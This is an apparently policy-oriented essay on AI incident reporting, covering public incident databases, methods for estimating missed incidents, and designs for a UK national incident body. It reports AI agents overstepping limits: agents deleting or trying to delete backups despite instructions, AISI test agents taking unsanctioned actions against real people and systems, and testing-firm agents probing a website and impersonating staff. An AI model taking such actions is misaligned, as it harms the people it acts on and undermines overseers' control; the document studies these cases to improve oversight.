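Suppose the law protected Firm B well enough that it sent a central body a candid report on how its agent deleted the clinic's backups. The body's staff would have to check whether the report was accurate, compare it with others and warn the people who could prevent a repeat. Premise 4 is that the staff could check and combine such reports, and premise 5 is that the people they warned would act. Two public databases already combine reports of AI incidents from around the world, but they rely largely on journalists to establish what happened.

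### Two public databases

The AI Incident Database depends on human editors, who collect news stories and other public documents and merge reports of the same event into a single entry, according to TIME. By January 2026 they had collected and annotated more than 5,000 reports by hand (McGregor, 2026, *Funding the AIID*). In mid-November the database reached entry number 1,828. Some recent entries come directly from the organisations involved. For example, a Japanese city announced that a self-driving bus had hit a stone wall, and a New York medical centre told patients that a research study had used their data without authorisation.

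The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service first processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event is given the most common label, so an incident is recorded as a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard. Another model writes a summary and compares it with the ten most similar entries to decide whether the event is already in the monitor.

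On 2 December 2026 the OECD's *AIM* page showed about 19,533 entries, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The OECD total was 18,935 when its newest entry was dated 10 November, so *AIM* was growing by about 28 entries a day.

Many of these entries would be of little use to an engineer. On 1 December the hazards included a plan to put a data centre into orbit and a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could make asset prices collapse. One entry labelled as an incident described a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in the United Kingdom. The monitor merged that test with a real attack on Canadian government networks, which also seems to have had its own entry.

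The OECD acknowledges that it does not verify the articles and that coverage published more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry. These separate entries are a particular problem for incidents inside developers, because the facts often emerge over several months. Human editors can add late reports to old entries, but they cannot read 150,000 articles a day.

### What news reports leave out

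Both databases depend on what journalists choose to cover, and the AI Incident Database also depends on what its editors look for. It added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, and 148 between May and July, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, and an earlier roundup by Atherton, one of its editors. At least 15 of the 148 concerned Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. The search preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored, but it does not show that Kosovo has unusually many AI incidents.

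Trends are just as hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the OECD's count rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025. Part of any such rise may come from journalists paying more attention to AI. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a paper based on the OECD's monitor, sorts the coverage into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share is rising, falling or intermittent. A theme's share could fall because the problem had become rarer or because editors had lost interest in it. Neither database records how much people use AI. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that people trust aviation because the government knows how safe flying is per mile, and nobody has a similar figure for AI.

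News reports capture harm to the public better than they capture failures inside developers. Someone who loses money to a faked video knows about the loss and can tell the police or a reporter. When an engineer at Firm A stops an agent from deleting backups, nobody outside the firm has a loss to report. Of the 148 entries from May to July, 27 concerned scams and impersonation, and only 11 concerned agents, cybersecurity and similar operational failures. The editors had not yet processed several agent incidents from late July, so the next batch may have a different mix. But those incidents became public only because somebody disclosed or discovered them.

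Outsiders can sometimes find agents' activity without help from a developer or a newspaper. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used a public web archive and a website-scanning service to reconstruct what agents had done on government sites. The method works only for activity on the open internet, and it does not always identify the model or its operator. Transluce, the research group that published the work, lists one case in its *Incident Investigations* as "Model and operator unknown".

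McGregor had hoped to fill these gaps with a federation, in which companies and governments would keep their own collections of incidents and share the data. McGregor writes that after eight years it "has not materialized in the way we hoped". Other databases exist, but the main ones index much the same public reports. The federation still lacks collections from insiders who saw the failures.

McGregor thinks the companies are absent mainly because they fear lawsuits. Governments are also reluctant to collect records of harm, because doing so could increase the liabilities of powerful companies. Collecting reports of security flaws is widely accepted, so McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents. That seems politically realistic, although a security collection, like the cybersecurity law of 2015, would leave out many AI incidents.

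### Estimating how many incidents are missing

A central body with two lists of incidents could try to estimate how many incidents appear on neither. Suppose list A holds 200 events from one year, list B holds 150, and 30 are on both. List A contains 30 of list B's 150 events, or 20%. If list B is a fair sample of all events that year, list A should also contain about 20% of them, which puts the total at about 1,000 (200 / 0.2). Together the lists hold 320 different events, so about 680 would be missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

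The method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other incident to be on the second. Lists drawn from the same newspapers break this assumption. Suppose 1,000 incidents happened and newspapers covered 300 of them. List A includes 200 of the 300, and list B independently includes 150. List A has two thirds of the incidents in the newspapers, so it should have about two thirds of list B's incidents, or 100. The estimated total is then 200 × 150 / 100 = 300, which omits the 700 incidents that newspapers did not cover.

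That is the number of incidents the newspapers covered, and the other 700 have no effect on the calculation. The two lists would hold 250 different incidents between them, so a reader would think the lists were nearly complete when they had missed three quarters of the incidents.

The estimate can also be too high. If list A covers harm to the public and list B covers near-misses inside companies, hardly any event could be on both. An overlap of five would give an estimate of 6,000, whatever the true number. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If editors failed to recognise 10 of the 30 shared events in the first example, it would rise from 1,000 to 1,500.

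An estimate from the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would therefore probably be closer to the number of incidents that reach the press than to the number that happen. A better second list would cover the same kinds of event but not depend on journalists. It could come from a random sample of developers' logs, for example.

### Confirming and reproducing an incident

To turn a report into a useful warning, somebody has to confirm the event, reproduce it if that is safe, merge the report with any duplicates, judge how serious the event was, find the cause, write advice and revise the advice when models change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) went through most of these steps after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests targeted real people in July 2026.

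AISI could confirm the incident fairly easily because it had the logs. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff then reviewed all 122 runs with software and by hand, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

An outsider has much less evidence. In October, AI agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events. The group could confirm what had reached its site, but it did not name the models because it had not independently verified which were involved. A central body could ask Trajectory for the logs.

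Even a body with legal powers would sometimes find the evidence gone. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that logs may be incomplete or corrupted and that customers may have changed the system since the incident, but they don't think this should stop anyone from collecting incidents. One classification scheme that researchers have applied to the database marks each statement about a failure as known or only potential, so that readers can tell evidence from informed guesses. In the clinic's case, the deletion would be marked as known, while Firm B's explanation that the agent ignored a written instruction would be marked as potential until someone had read the firm's logs.

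Investigators can try to reproduce an incident in a sealed copy of the original setting, but a few attempts may prove little. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, or about 21%. If each new run had the same chance, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions in ten runs, and a careless investigator might then dismiss a true report. With twenty runs, that chance would fall below one in a hundred. A sealed copy might reproduce the behaviour less often than this, because some of AISI's agents found and used accounts and files that earlier agents had left online, which the copy would not contain.

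### Merging duplicates and judging severity

Several actions can belong to one incident. Most of AISI's 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, and AISI grouped them into a few connected behaviours. Other cases are harder to divide into incidents. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues ask whether that was one incident or a separate one for each family, and note that nobody can say exactly when it started or ended. The AI Incident Database's editors have proposed recording repeats as "variants" of a known incident if they involve the same system, the same causes and similar harm. If Firm B's agent deleted a second clinic's backups, the body could record it as a variant, leaving its staff free to investigate something new.

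Severity is a matter of judgement, and even experts differ about it. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.31 on the severity of harm, which statisticians conventionally call fair, and 0.56 on the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. The scale weights disagreements by the square of the gap between ratings, so ratings of 1 and 4 count nine times as heavily as ratings of 2 and 3.

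The reviewers then settled their differences, and the researchers compared eight AI models' answers with the agreed ones. On severity, several models matched the agreed answers as well as the reviewers had matched each other. On the EU categories, four of the eight scored below zero, or worse than chance. The researchers asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to suggest clearer instructions. With those instructions, it matched or beat the human level on all five classification schemes in the study.

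This is encouraging, but matching the reviewers on severity was an easy test. The researchers also used the same ten incidents to develop the new instructions and to make the final comparison, so the result may not hold for other incidents. When they ran each model three times on the same incident, Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94% on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the least, at 69%. Consistency is useful, but a model can be consistently wrong. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimated from spot checks that, in an earlier version of the tracker, about a fifth of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a person's.

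No public database has the staff to read every report, and models are probably good enough to sort a long queue. But letting one severity score decide who receives a warning would be unwise. Questions of fact, such as whether the agent changed a real system or a person stopped it, should produce less disagreement than a score, and the answers should be more informative to recipients.

### Finding the cause and writing advice

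People can agree about what happened in an incident and still disagree about why. MINT Research's newsletter *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic partly blamed a test that gave an invented target the same name as a real website. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the testing firm Irregular, describes what seems to be the same mistake. Irregular's engineers usually check whether an invented company name belongs to anyone, but this time they missed a little-known domain. The models still stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, so the name cannot fully explain why a few of them left it.

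Tim Hua objected on LessWrong to Anthropic's July account the day it came out. Hua argued that the models had rationalised their actions, and wanted Anthropic to examine their internal states and saved versions from earlier in training before deciding what the models had believed. The August follow-up did not settle whether the models had knowingly disregarded evidence about where they were. That question matters for training and may take months to answer.

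Other developers can check their own test environments before anyone knows what caused an incident. To avoid a backlog like Beaufort's at the Hydrographic Office, a central body could send a short alert once it had confirmed the incident, state what it did not yet know, and report the cause later.

Advice also needs revising as models improve. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, a risk it had judged acceptable with earlier models. It admits that it was too slow to revisit that judgement as capabilities advanced.

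### Lessons from software vulnerabilities

In November 2026 NIST listed incident information sharing as an area that needs more work. Computer security already has two conventions that an AI scheme could borrow.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, or CVE, started in 1999 and gives each publicly disclosed software flaw its own number. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, is CVE-2014-0160. A supplier, a customer and a security company can all use that number to be sure they mean the same flaw. Hundreds of organisations, including many software companies, are authorised to assign numbers. They can reserve one before they publish the details, so the supplier often has time to prepare a repair first.

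AI incidents would fit this system only partly. A software flaw belongs to particular versions of a program, and installing a corrected version usually removes it. But an agent's tendency to ignore written instructions might appear in 5% of one model's runs and 20% of another's, and nobody may know how to remove it. A number could still identify that tendency, alongside a list of the models tested and their results.

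The other convention is the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels showing how far a recipient may pass information on. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. Under the current version:

- RED is for the individual recipients only.
- AMBER+STRICT may go to people in the recipient's organisation who need it.
- AMBER may also go to the organisation's clients who need it.
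- GREEN may circulate within the recipient's professional community but not in public.
- CLEAR has no limit.

The choice of amber label would matter a great deal to the clinic. If a central body sent developers an AMBER+STRICT alert about agents that delete backups, they could lock their own files but could not warn hospitals. They could warn hospitals if the alert were marked plain AMBER. The labels have no legal force by themselves, so a body that relied on them would need to stop sending alerts to recipients who ignored them.

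### Who should receive what

A body could distribute a lesson in several ways, each with a different drawback.

| Method | Suitable label | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | CLEAR | Customers and researchers can use and check it | May help attackers and embarrass the reporter |
| De-identified summary | CLEAR | Reaches everyone with less risk to the reporter | May be too vague, and rivals may guess the source |
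| Access for vetted developers | AMBER+STRICT | Enough detail to reproduce the failure | Leaves out customers and smaller firms |
| Immediate private alert | RED or AMBER | Reaches those in danger first | May be wrong or incomplete |

Publishing the details of a flaw can alert attackers to it. On 7 March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, widely used web software, announced a serious flaw and released a fix. The US government issued a warning the next day. By 10 March attackers had scanned the systems of the credit agency Equifax and found the flaw there.

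The case for secrecy has limits. Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects faked videos, told Bloomberg Government that when organisations hide a breach, only the attackers know about it. Many lessons from AI incidents would also give a criminal almost no help. The advice to lock backup files rather than rely on a written instruction, for example, could go to everyone at once. More sensitive details can go first to the people affected. AISI told GitHub, the platform its agents had used, before publishing its account, and did not name the software project the agents had attacked.

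Researchers who find a software flaw often give the supplier about 90 days before they publish it. A fixed delay would suit AI less well, because a developer can disconnect a test from the internet in an afternoon but may need a new round of training to change how a model behaves. A national body could base the delay on how long the repair takes, and set a final date so that a developer could not postpone publication forever. It could also issue different versions of a warning, as the Hydrographic Office did with its wartime notices.

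Removing names would protect developers less than it protects pilots. Suppose five companies could have filed a report. Each rival knows that it did not file the report, so it has four candidates left. If the rival also learns from the summary that the model was unreleased and could use the live internet during tests, it might rule out two more and have an even chance of guessing correctly. A news story about a similar event could then reveal which company filed the report.

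Leaving more details out of a summary makes its source harder to guess, but eventually the summary becomes useless. Lessons about a model's surroundings are easier to share anonymously than findings about its behaviour, which usually have to name or describe the model. For example, a warning to check invented company names against real websites is useful without any information about the model. A body could also combine several reports into one warning or, if nobody was in danger in the meantime, wait until a second developer had reported the same fault.

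### Whether recipients act on warnings

Equifax is also a warning about premise 5. The company received a correct, free and timely alert from the government and passed it to its staff, with an instruction to install the repair within 48 hours. Nobody repaired the system through which attackers began stealing data in May. They eventually took the personal details of about 147 million people.

The US government later stopped relying on warnings alone for its own computers. Since 2021 it has kept a shorter list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and civilian federal agencies must repair them by set dates. This suggests that busy staff need more than a long catalogue to know what to do first. A central body for AI might prompt more action by issuing ten alerts a year, each with one specific check to carry out, than by publishing a thousand well-organised records.

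People who read the AI Incident Database may have learned a lot, but nobody has counted how many changed a product as a result. McGregor reports that the database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, and that its traffic in November alone was equivalent to nearly 80,000 downloads of the whole collection. McGregor suspects that some of those users were AI agents.

The evidence from AI developers is mixed. Anthropic responded quickly to OpenAI's disclosure in July, searching its records within days. In August, AISI published lessons for other evaluators, including advice to assume that a capable model may act beyond its remit, but less than three months later Trajectory's agents were probing Epoch AI's website. Neither AISI nor Epoch AI says whether Trajectory's staff had read the advice. If they had not, AISI needed a better way to reach testing firms. Otherwise, either the advice was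 too general or they did not follow it, and sending it to more people would not have helped. A central body could find out which explanation was right by asking each recipient to report what it had checked and changed.

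## What a national AI incident body would need

A central body would need staff to ask testing firms whether they had read AISI's advice, and the firms would need some reason to answer. Several organisations have proposed a body that could do this kind of work. They agree that news reports are not enough to base AI policy on, but disagree about whether companies should have to report and who should receive the reports.

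### The main proposals

The main British plan comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank. Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* (2024) recommended three steps to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government would first record incidents in its own use of AI, such as a system that wrongly stops someone's benefits. It would then ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were. Finally, it would build a team in the department to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database.

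*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), written for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a voluntary national hub. Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, set out nearly the same plan. Both plans would put the hub at NIST, which sets technical standards but does not regulate companies. CSET would combine compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public.

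| | CLTR | Voluntary hub | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Government's own AI, then the worst gaps | Incidents and hazards, as the OECD defines them | Incidents in all sectors |
| Duty to report | To settle after consultation | None | For certain incidents |
| Recipient | Technology department | NIST | An independent outside body |
| Protection | To settle after consultation | Confidentiality, optional anonymity, safeguards for whistleblowers | Allowances for privacy and each field's rules |
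| Publication | Possibly, for government incidents | A less detailed public version | Safety recommendations |
| Investigation | Department staff | Hub staff follow up credible reports | A separate agency |

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make reporting a legal duty and treat advanced AI as a "security-critical" sector, like civil nuclear power. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a government database whose contributors would receive bulletins and trend analysis in return. GovAI's brief puts more emphasis on what happens after a report, including repair plans and follow-up checks.

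Wei and Heim do not design a body. Their seven choices for a designer are:

- whether the goal is to learn from failures or to hold companies to account;
- who sends and receives reports;
- whether the reports concern safety, security or people's rights;
- how close to harm an event must have come;
- whether the law compels anyone to report;
- who may know the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does next.

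The design of a national incident body depends largely on whether its goal is to learn from failures or to hold companies to account. Learning requires candid reports that include near-misses, so the body has reason to keep names confidential, while accountability requires names and mostly concerns cases of actual harm. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both goals, because the two call for opposite designs.

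CLTR has since turned to emergencies. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a CLTR report of September 2025 examined how ready the country was for AI-related security incidents. The think tank has also started counting incidents itself, through its Loss of Control Observatory. The Observatory had counted 1,664 by August 2026, according to a brief online summary, 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*. July accounted for 306 of them, nearly twice the June figure. News of the Hugging Face break-in came out that month, so more people may simply have been looking for incidents.

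### One body or several

A company that has just stopped a misbehaving agent should not have to work out which of several offices to notify. In US cybersecurity, Wei and Heim cite a count of 22 federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which duplicate one another. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center handles this better. It takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through a single contact point, then sends each to the right agency.

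Several channels can collect more reports than a single channel. A study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft estimated that 91% were reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added detail to another 7%.

For the United Kingdom, this evidence favours a single intake desk, with existing regulators keeping their own reporting duties. CSET's version of a federated system would help, because every agency would collect the same minimum information and add what its field required. But if the desk automatically forwarded reports to regulators, people who called in confidence could end up admitting fault to a regulator. Staff would have to explain at the start of each call what they were legally required to pass on, and ask permission to share anything else.

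A desk would also receive few customer complaints unless companies forwarded them. The clinic that lost its patient records, for example, would probably call Firm B. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, people with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time.

### Whether the recipient may also punish

One reason to separate incident collection from enforcement is that companies are likely to be more candid with an office that cannot fine them. Another, given by Wei and Heim, is that a regulator may avoid asking for reports if a large number would make it look like it had failed.

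But neutrality does not guarantee reports. NASA also runs a confidential reporting scheme for American railways, modelled on the one for aviation. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers could easily do the same, especially as they have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

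Enforcement has benefits too, which is a reason to keep an enforcer alongside the incident body, as aviation does. One study found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by about 10%, perhaps because companies took more care. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had taken the key. Complaints about data breaches were about 13% lower in states that closed this loophole.

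*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites a 2014 EU aviation regulation that makes some incident reports mandatory and others voluntary, protects reporters from punishment, and requires reports to be de-identified. An AI scheme could copy this by having one office receive reports and another enforce the duty to report. The first would issue a dated receipt for each report. The second could fine a company that had no receipt for an incident it was obliged to report, but could not read the reports. If somebody had suffered serious harm, the second office would investigate from the logs, as it would have done anyway.

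English health care has a similar body, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body. Since October 2023 it has had the power to demand evidence about serious failures. The law generally stops it from passing that evidence on, and it cannot punish anyone. But in 2025 a review for the government recommended moving it into the Care Quality Commission, a regulator with the power to punish.

The American hub is weaker on this point than its promise of confidentiality suggests. Croxton and colleagues would let its staff share incidents with the Department of Justice and the FTC, while taking steps to limit retribution against the companies that reported them. A company's lawyers would want to know exactly what those steps were before the company reported anything.

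### How far from ministers it should sit

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models for the US government. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article of 8 November carried by ABC News, quotes two former officials as saying that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. One director had lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

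Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the President could bring it prominence and money. More money would help, since its $10m annual budget is about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

The order of events does not show why publication stopped. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report in The Information, the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials in about April to help run the centre. By August, Congress was asking about the missing reports. The cause may have been White House influence or the loss of staff and directors. Either would do equal damage to an incident body, because developers would have little reason to keep sending reports to an office that published nothing.

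Being close to ministers helps in an emergency. The AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). A charity could not count on such access. But ministers can also reorganise the departments and bodies under them. CLTR addressed its plan to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and by autumn 2026 there was a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

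Who approves the body's warnings probably matters more than whether it is part of a government department. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the transport department but reaches its own conclusions. An AI body could have similar freedom if its head served a fixed term, Parliament set its budget several years ahead, and the law required it to publish warnings whether or not a minister consented. A minister might still need to delay a warning for security reasons, but should have to record the reason and the date the delay will end.

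### Whether to begin with security incidents

McGregor considers security the politically easiest place to start, and also asks governments to label the result clearly as AI security data so that nobody mistakes it for a record of all AI incidents.

The drawback is that security and safety call for different habits. Wei and Heim distinguish security measures, which protect an AI system from outsiders, from safety measures, which protect outsiders from the system. Staff used to keeping security flaws quiet until someone patches them might be slow to publish warnings about unsafe behaviour, which seldom has a quick fix.

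A body that took only security incidents would have accepted three of the most serious cases of 2026: the Hugging Face break-in, the breach of Australia's Medicare portal and the attacks by AISI's agents. Like the cybersecurity law of 2015, it would probably have left out the false tip to the Philadelphia police, Firm A's near-miss and the clinic's lost records.

The security route may be politically easier in Britain anyway, because the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is already before Parliament. In September the government broadened its test for reporting cyber incidents, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Opposition members have tried to add AI to the bill. In February the shadow minister Ben Spencer moved an amendment about machine-learning systems that fail in ways new to their sector (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). It would have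 covered some near-misses, because it included failures whose effects somebody had prevented.

The body might do better to start with unauthorised actions by AI agents, whether or not they breached anyone's security. This category is close to what NIST and its partner agencies call control incidents. It would cover the break-ins, the visa applications and probably Firm A's backups, but leave out fraud and most other misuse. The body could still borrow secure storage and on-call staff from the cybersecurity agencies.

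### What "national" can mean

The Admiralty could give orders to a captain off Brazil because it employed him. It had no authority over foreign hydrographers, so Parry relied on diplomats to buy their charts. A British AI incident body would have about as little authority over a developer in San Francisco as Parry had over the Spanish chart office. Its nearest equivalent to a naval captain is a civil servant who uses AI, because the government can order its own departments to report incidents. This makes the first step in CLTR's plan the easiest to enforce.

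AISI cannot order developers to do anything. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but notes that developers share those models only by choice. The government's 2025 memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI are also voluntary. In November a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of statutory access to models, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems.

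*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether they have an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report, coverage of near-misses, formal arrangements for sharing and published records of particular cases. AISI's account of its own agents is a published record, but Britain has little else that would clearly meet these criteria.

Ministers have sent conflicting signals about whether this will change. In October the Chinese technology news site TMTPost reported that the government was preparing to make frontier AI companies report safety risks and accept monitoring (*英国政府拟强制前沿人工智能企业报告安全风险并接受监测*). That month the government also proposed a new clause for the cyber bill. The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith,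 2026). But on 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone (*Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, Business Quarter, 2026).

Reynolds was talking about testing, and his argument is weaker against a duty to report. A developer that already files a report with the EU could send the British body a copy at little extra cost. The main difficulty is that the report might be used against the developer in court. Suppose Firm A is based in California and earns £200m a year from British customers. It would not give up that income to avoid £1m of paperwork, but it might if its lawyers feared that a British report could lose it a £300m lawsuit in the US. Parliament could keep the report out of British courts, but an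 American judge would decide whether Firm A had to hand over its own copy.

Even in a large market with heavy fines, companies do not report every incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian breach. It suggests that unclear wording in the law may partly explain this.

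A British government has several ways to obtain information, and a developer could get round each of them.

| Method | Whom it reaches | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to departments | Officials who use AI | Refuse to explain a failure to the department |
| Terms in public contracts | Companies that want government work | Decline the contract |
| Duties on British customers | Banks, hospitals and other users | Tell customers little about the cause |
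| A condition of selling in Britain | Foreign developers with British customers | Withdraw or delay a product |
| Exchange with another state | Developers that report there | Lobby that state not to share |

Public contracts look like the most practical of these to start with. A hospital or ministry could require its supplier to report near-misses with the same model anywhere in the world, without any new law. The supplier would weigh this requirement against the value of the contract, so one large contract for the whole public sector would get better terms than fifty small ones.

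### Exchange between states

The International Hydrographic Organization began as a bureau that chart-making nations set up in Monaco in 1921. It cannot order a member to survey a coast, but members cooperate because their ships sail in one another's waters and each needs the others' information. Together with the UN's shipping agency, it oversees a warning service that divides the oceans into 21 areas, with one country coordinating the warnings in each.

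Responsibility for AI is harder to divide between countries. If each country were responsible for the developers based there, the United States and China would cover nearly all the most advanced models. Britain would have few incidents of its own to share in return, so AISI's test results may be the best thing it has to offer. But the obvious American partner, CAISI, has a small budget, and its reports have stopped.

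Britain might need a national body before it could join any international exchange of AI incident reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally expects countries to have a national reporting system before they apply to join its international system for nuclear incidents. National offices can then pass on only the cases that matter to other countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with organisations like AISI, so Britain would have research partners, but few of them may have incident reports to share. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only three provisions that set both a deadline for reporting and a consequence for missing it, two of them from the EU.

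### One near-miss, from first call to published warning

Suppose Britain sets up a voluntary incident office that cannot punish anyone, and that Firm A's near-miss happens in its London branch.

On Monday an engineer refuses to let the agent delete the backups. Firm A's software may not flag the request, because the agent asked for permission as it should. If it doesn't, and the engineer doesn't report the request either, only she and two colleagues will know about it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

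The engineer tells her manager, who has to decide whether to ring the office. Firm A can choose not to report the incident without any outsider knowing. The engineer could ring the office herself, but her contract may forbid it, which is one reason the American hub's designers wanted protection for whistleblowers. In this case the manager rings on Tuesday. The duty officer asks whether anyone is in danger, what the agent tried to do and whether customers have the same agent. The officer stores the company's name separately from the account of the incident and gives the manager a numbered receipt.

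Firm A's written report arrives on Friday. The form has few required fields but leaves room for much more detail, as Croxton and colleagues recommend. Firm A's lawyers have removed the model's version and the results of the few hundred repeat runs. An analyst at the office explains why the runs matter, and a week later the company sends a summary of them but refuses to send the logs. An office that relies on voluntary reporting has to accept that, and even one with legal powers might wait months for files stored in California.

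In the third week the analyst asks AISI to recreate the task. AISI gets a description without the company's name, although its staff may guess it. They test one model from each of four developers 50 times, with a written instruction not to delete the backups. The agents try to delete them in 14, 9, 3 and 0 runs. (These results are invented.) Fifty runs without an attempt do not prove the fourth model safe. When AISI locks the files, none of the agents can delete them.

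The office can now publish a lesson about several models without relying on Firm A's figures or identifying the firm. It shows Firm A a draft. Firm A asks the office to cut the detail that nobody had opened the backups for a year, and the office agrees because the advice does not depend on it. If the rules had given Firm A a veto, it could have blocked the warning at this point.

The office warns developers immediately, and everyone else a week later, that agents clearing disk space may delete backups despite written instructions. It advises them to lock the backup files. Firm B and the clinic can both act on the warning without learning who reported the problem, though Firm B is free to ignore it. Firm A broke no rule and has not reported the problem to any regulator. A month later, the office asks developers what they changed and publishes the number that replied.

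Firm A could have refused at four points: the call, the full report, the logs and the publication. If a warning required its agreement at all four, and it had an 80% chance of agreeing at each, only about 41% of near-misses would lead to a warning (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the office tests the models itself and gives companies no veto over publication, it needs agreement only to the call and the report, which raises the figure to 64% (0.8 × 0.8). These figures treat each decision as independent. The real ones would depend on the company, since one that agrees to the call is more likely to agree to the rest. Even so, removing a chance to refuse may produce more warnings than asking companies again to be open.

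AISI is well suited to the testing described here but less suited to receiving incident reports, because its access to new models depends on the companies whose failures it would have to publicise. It has also had an incident of its own, and should not be the only body to judge it.

### The case against a new body

Much of this machinery arguably already exists. California and the EU receive reports of serious incidents, the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange findings, and CLTR and two public databases count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues found that existing schemes already define, monitor and report incidents inconsistently, so another form could make the data worse. It is hard to say how much a public body would duplicate the developers' private exchange, because the details of how they use it are unclear (Future of Life Institute, 2025). These are strong reasons not to create a separate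 British form, but weaker reasons not to create an office that accepts copies of foreign reports and concentrates on near-misses, which the Californian and EU laws mostly leave out.

A national body would probably be affordable. Croxton and colleagues put the American hub at $10m to $25m a year, which is between an eighth and a third of AISI's budget. They based the range on what other government programmes had received, not on a staffing plan. As a rough estimate, a small office might handle 300 reports a year at 20 hours each and ten investigations at 1,500 hours each. That comes to 21,000 hours, or about 13 full-time staff, not counting lawyers and security. Many of these staff would probably have to come from AISI's own testing teams.

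A central store would also raise the risk of theft. Suppose five developers each hold one file of unrepaired flaws, and each has a 2% chance of theft in any year. On average, thieves would take 0.1 files a year. If a central body with the same 2% chance keeps copies of all five, the average doubles to 0.2, and a single break-in there would expose every file. The body could reduce this risk by leaving detailed logs with the developers and deleting its own technical notes once a flaw was fixed, but it would then have fewer old records to study.

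False reassurance is harder to guard against. If the office received six reports in its first year, a minister might tell Parliament that serious failures were rare, when in fact most developers had not reported theirs. A developer might also advertise its membership to customers while reporting only trivial cases. The office could publish which companies had reported nothing and what share of their logs they had searched, but this might embarrass members into leaving, since the scheme would be voluntary.

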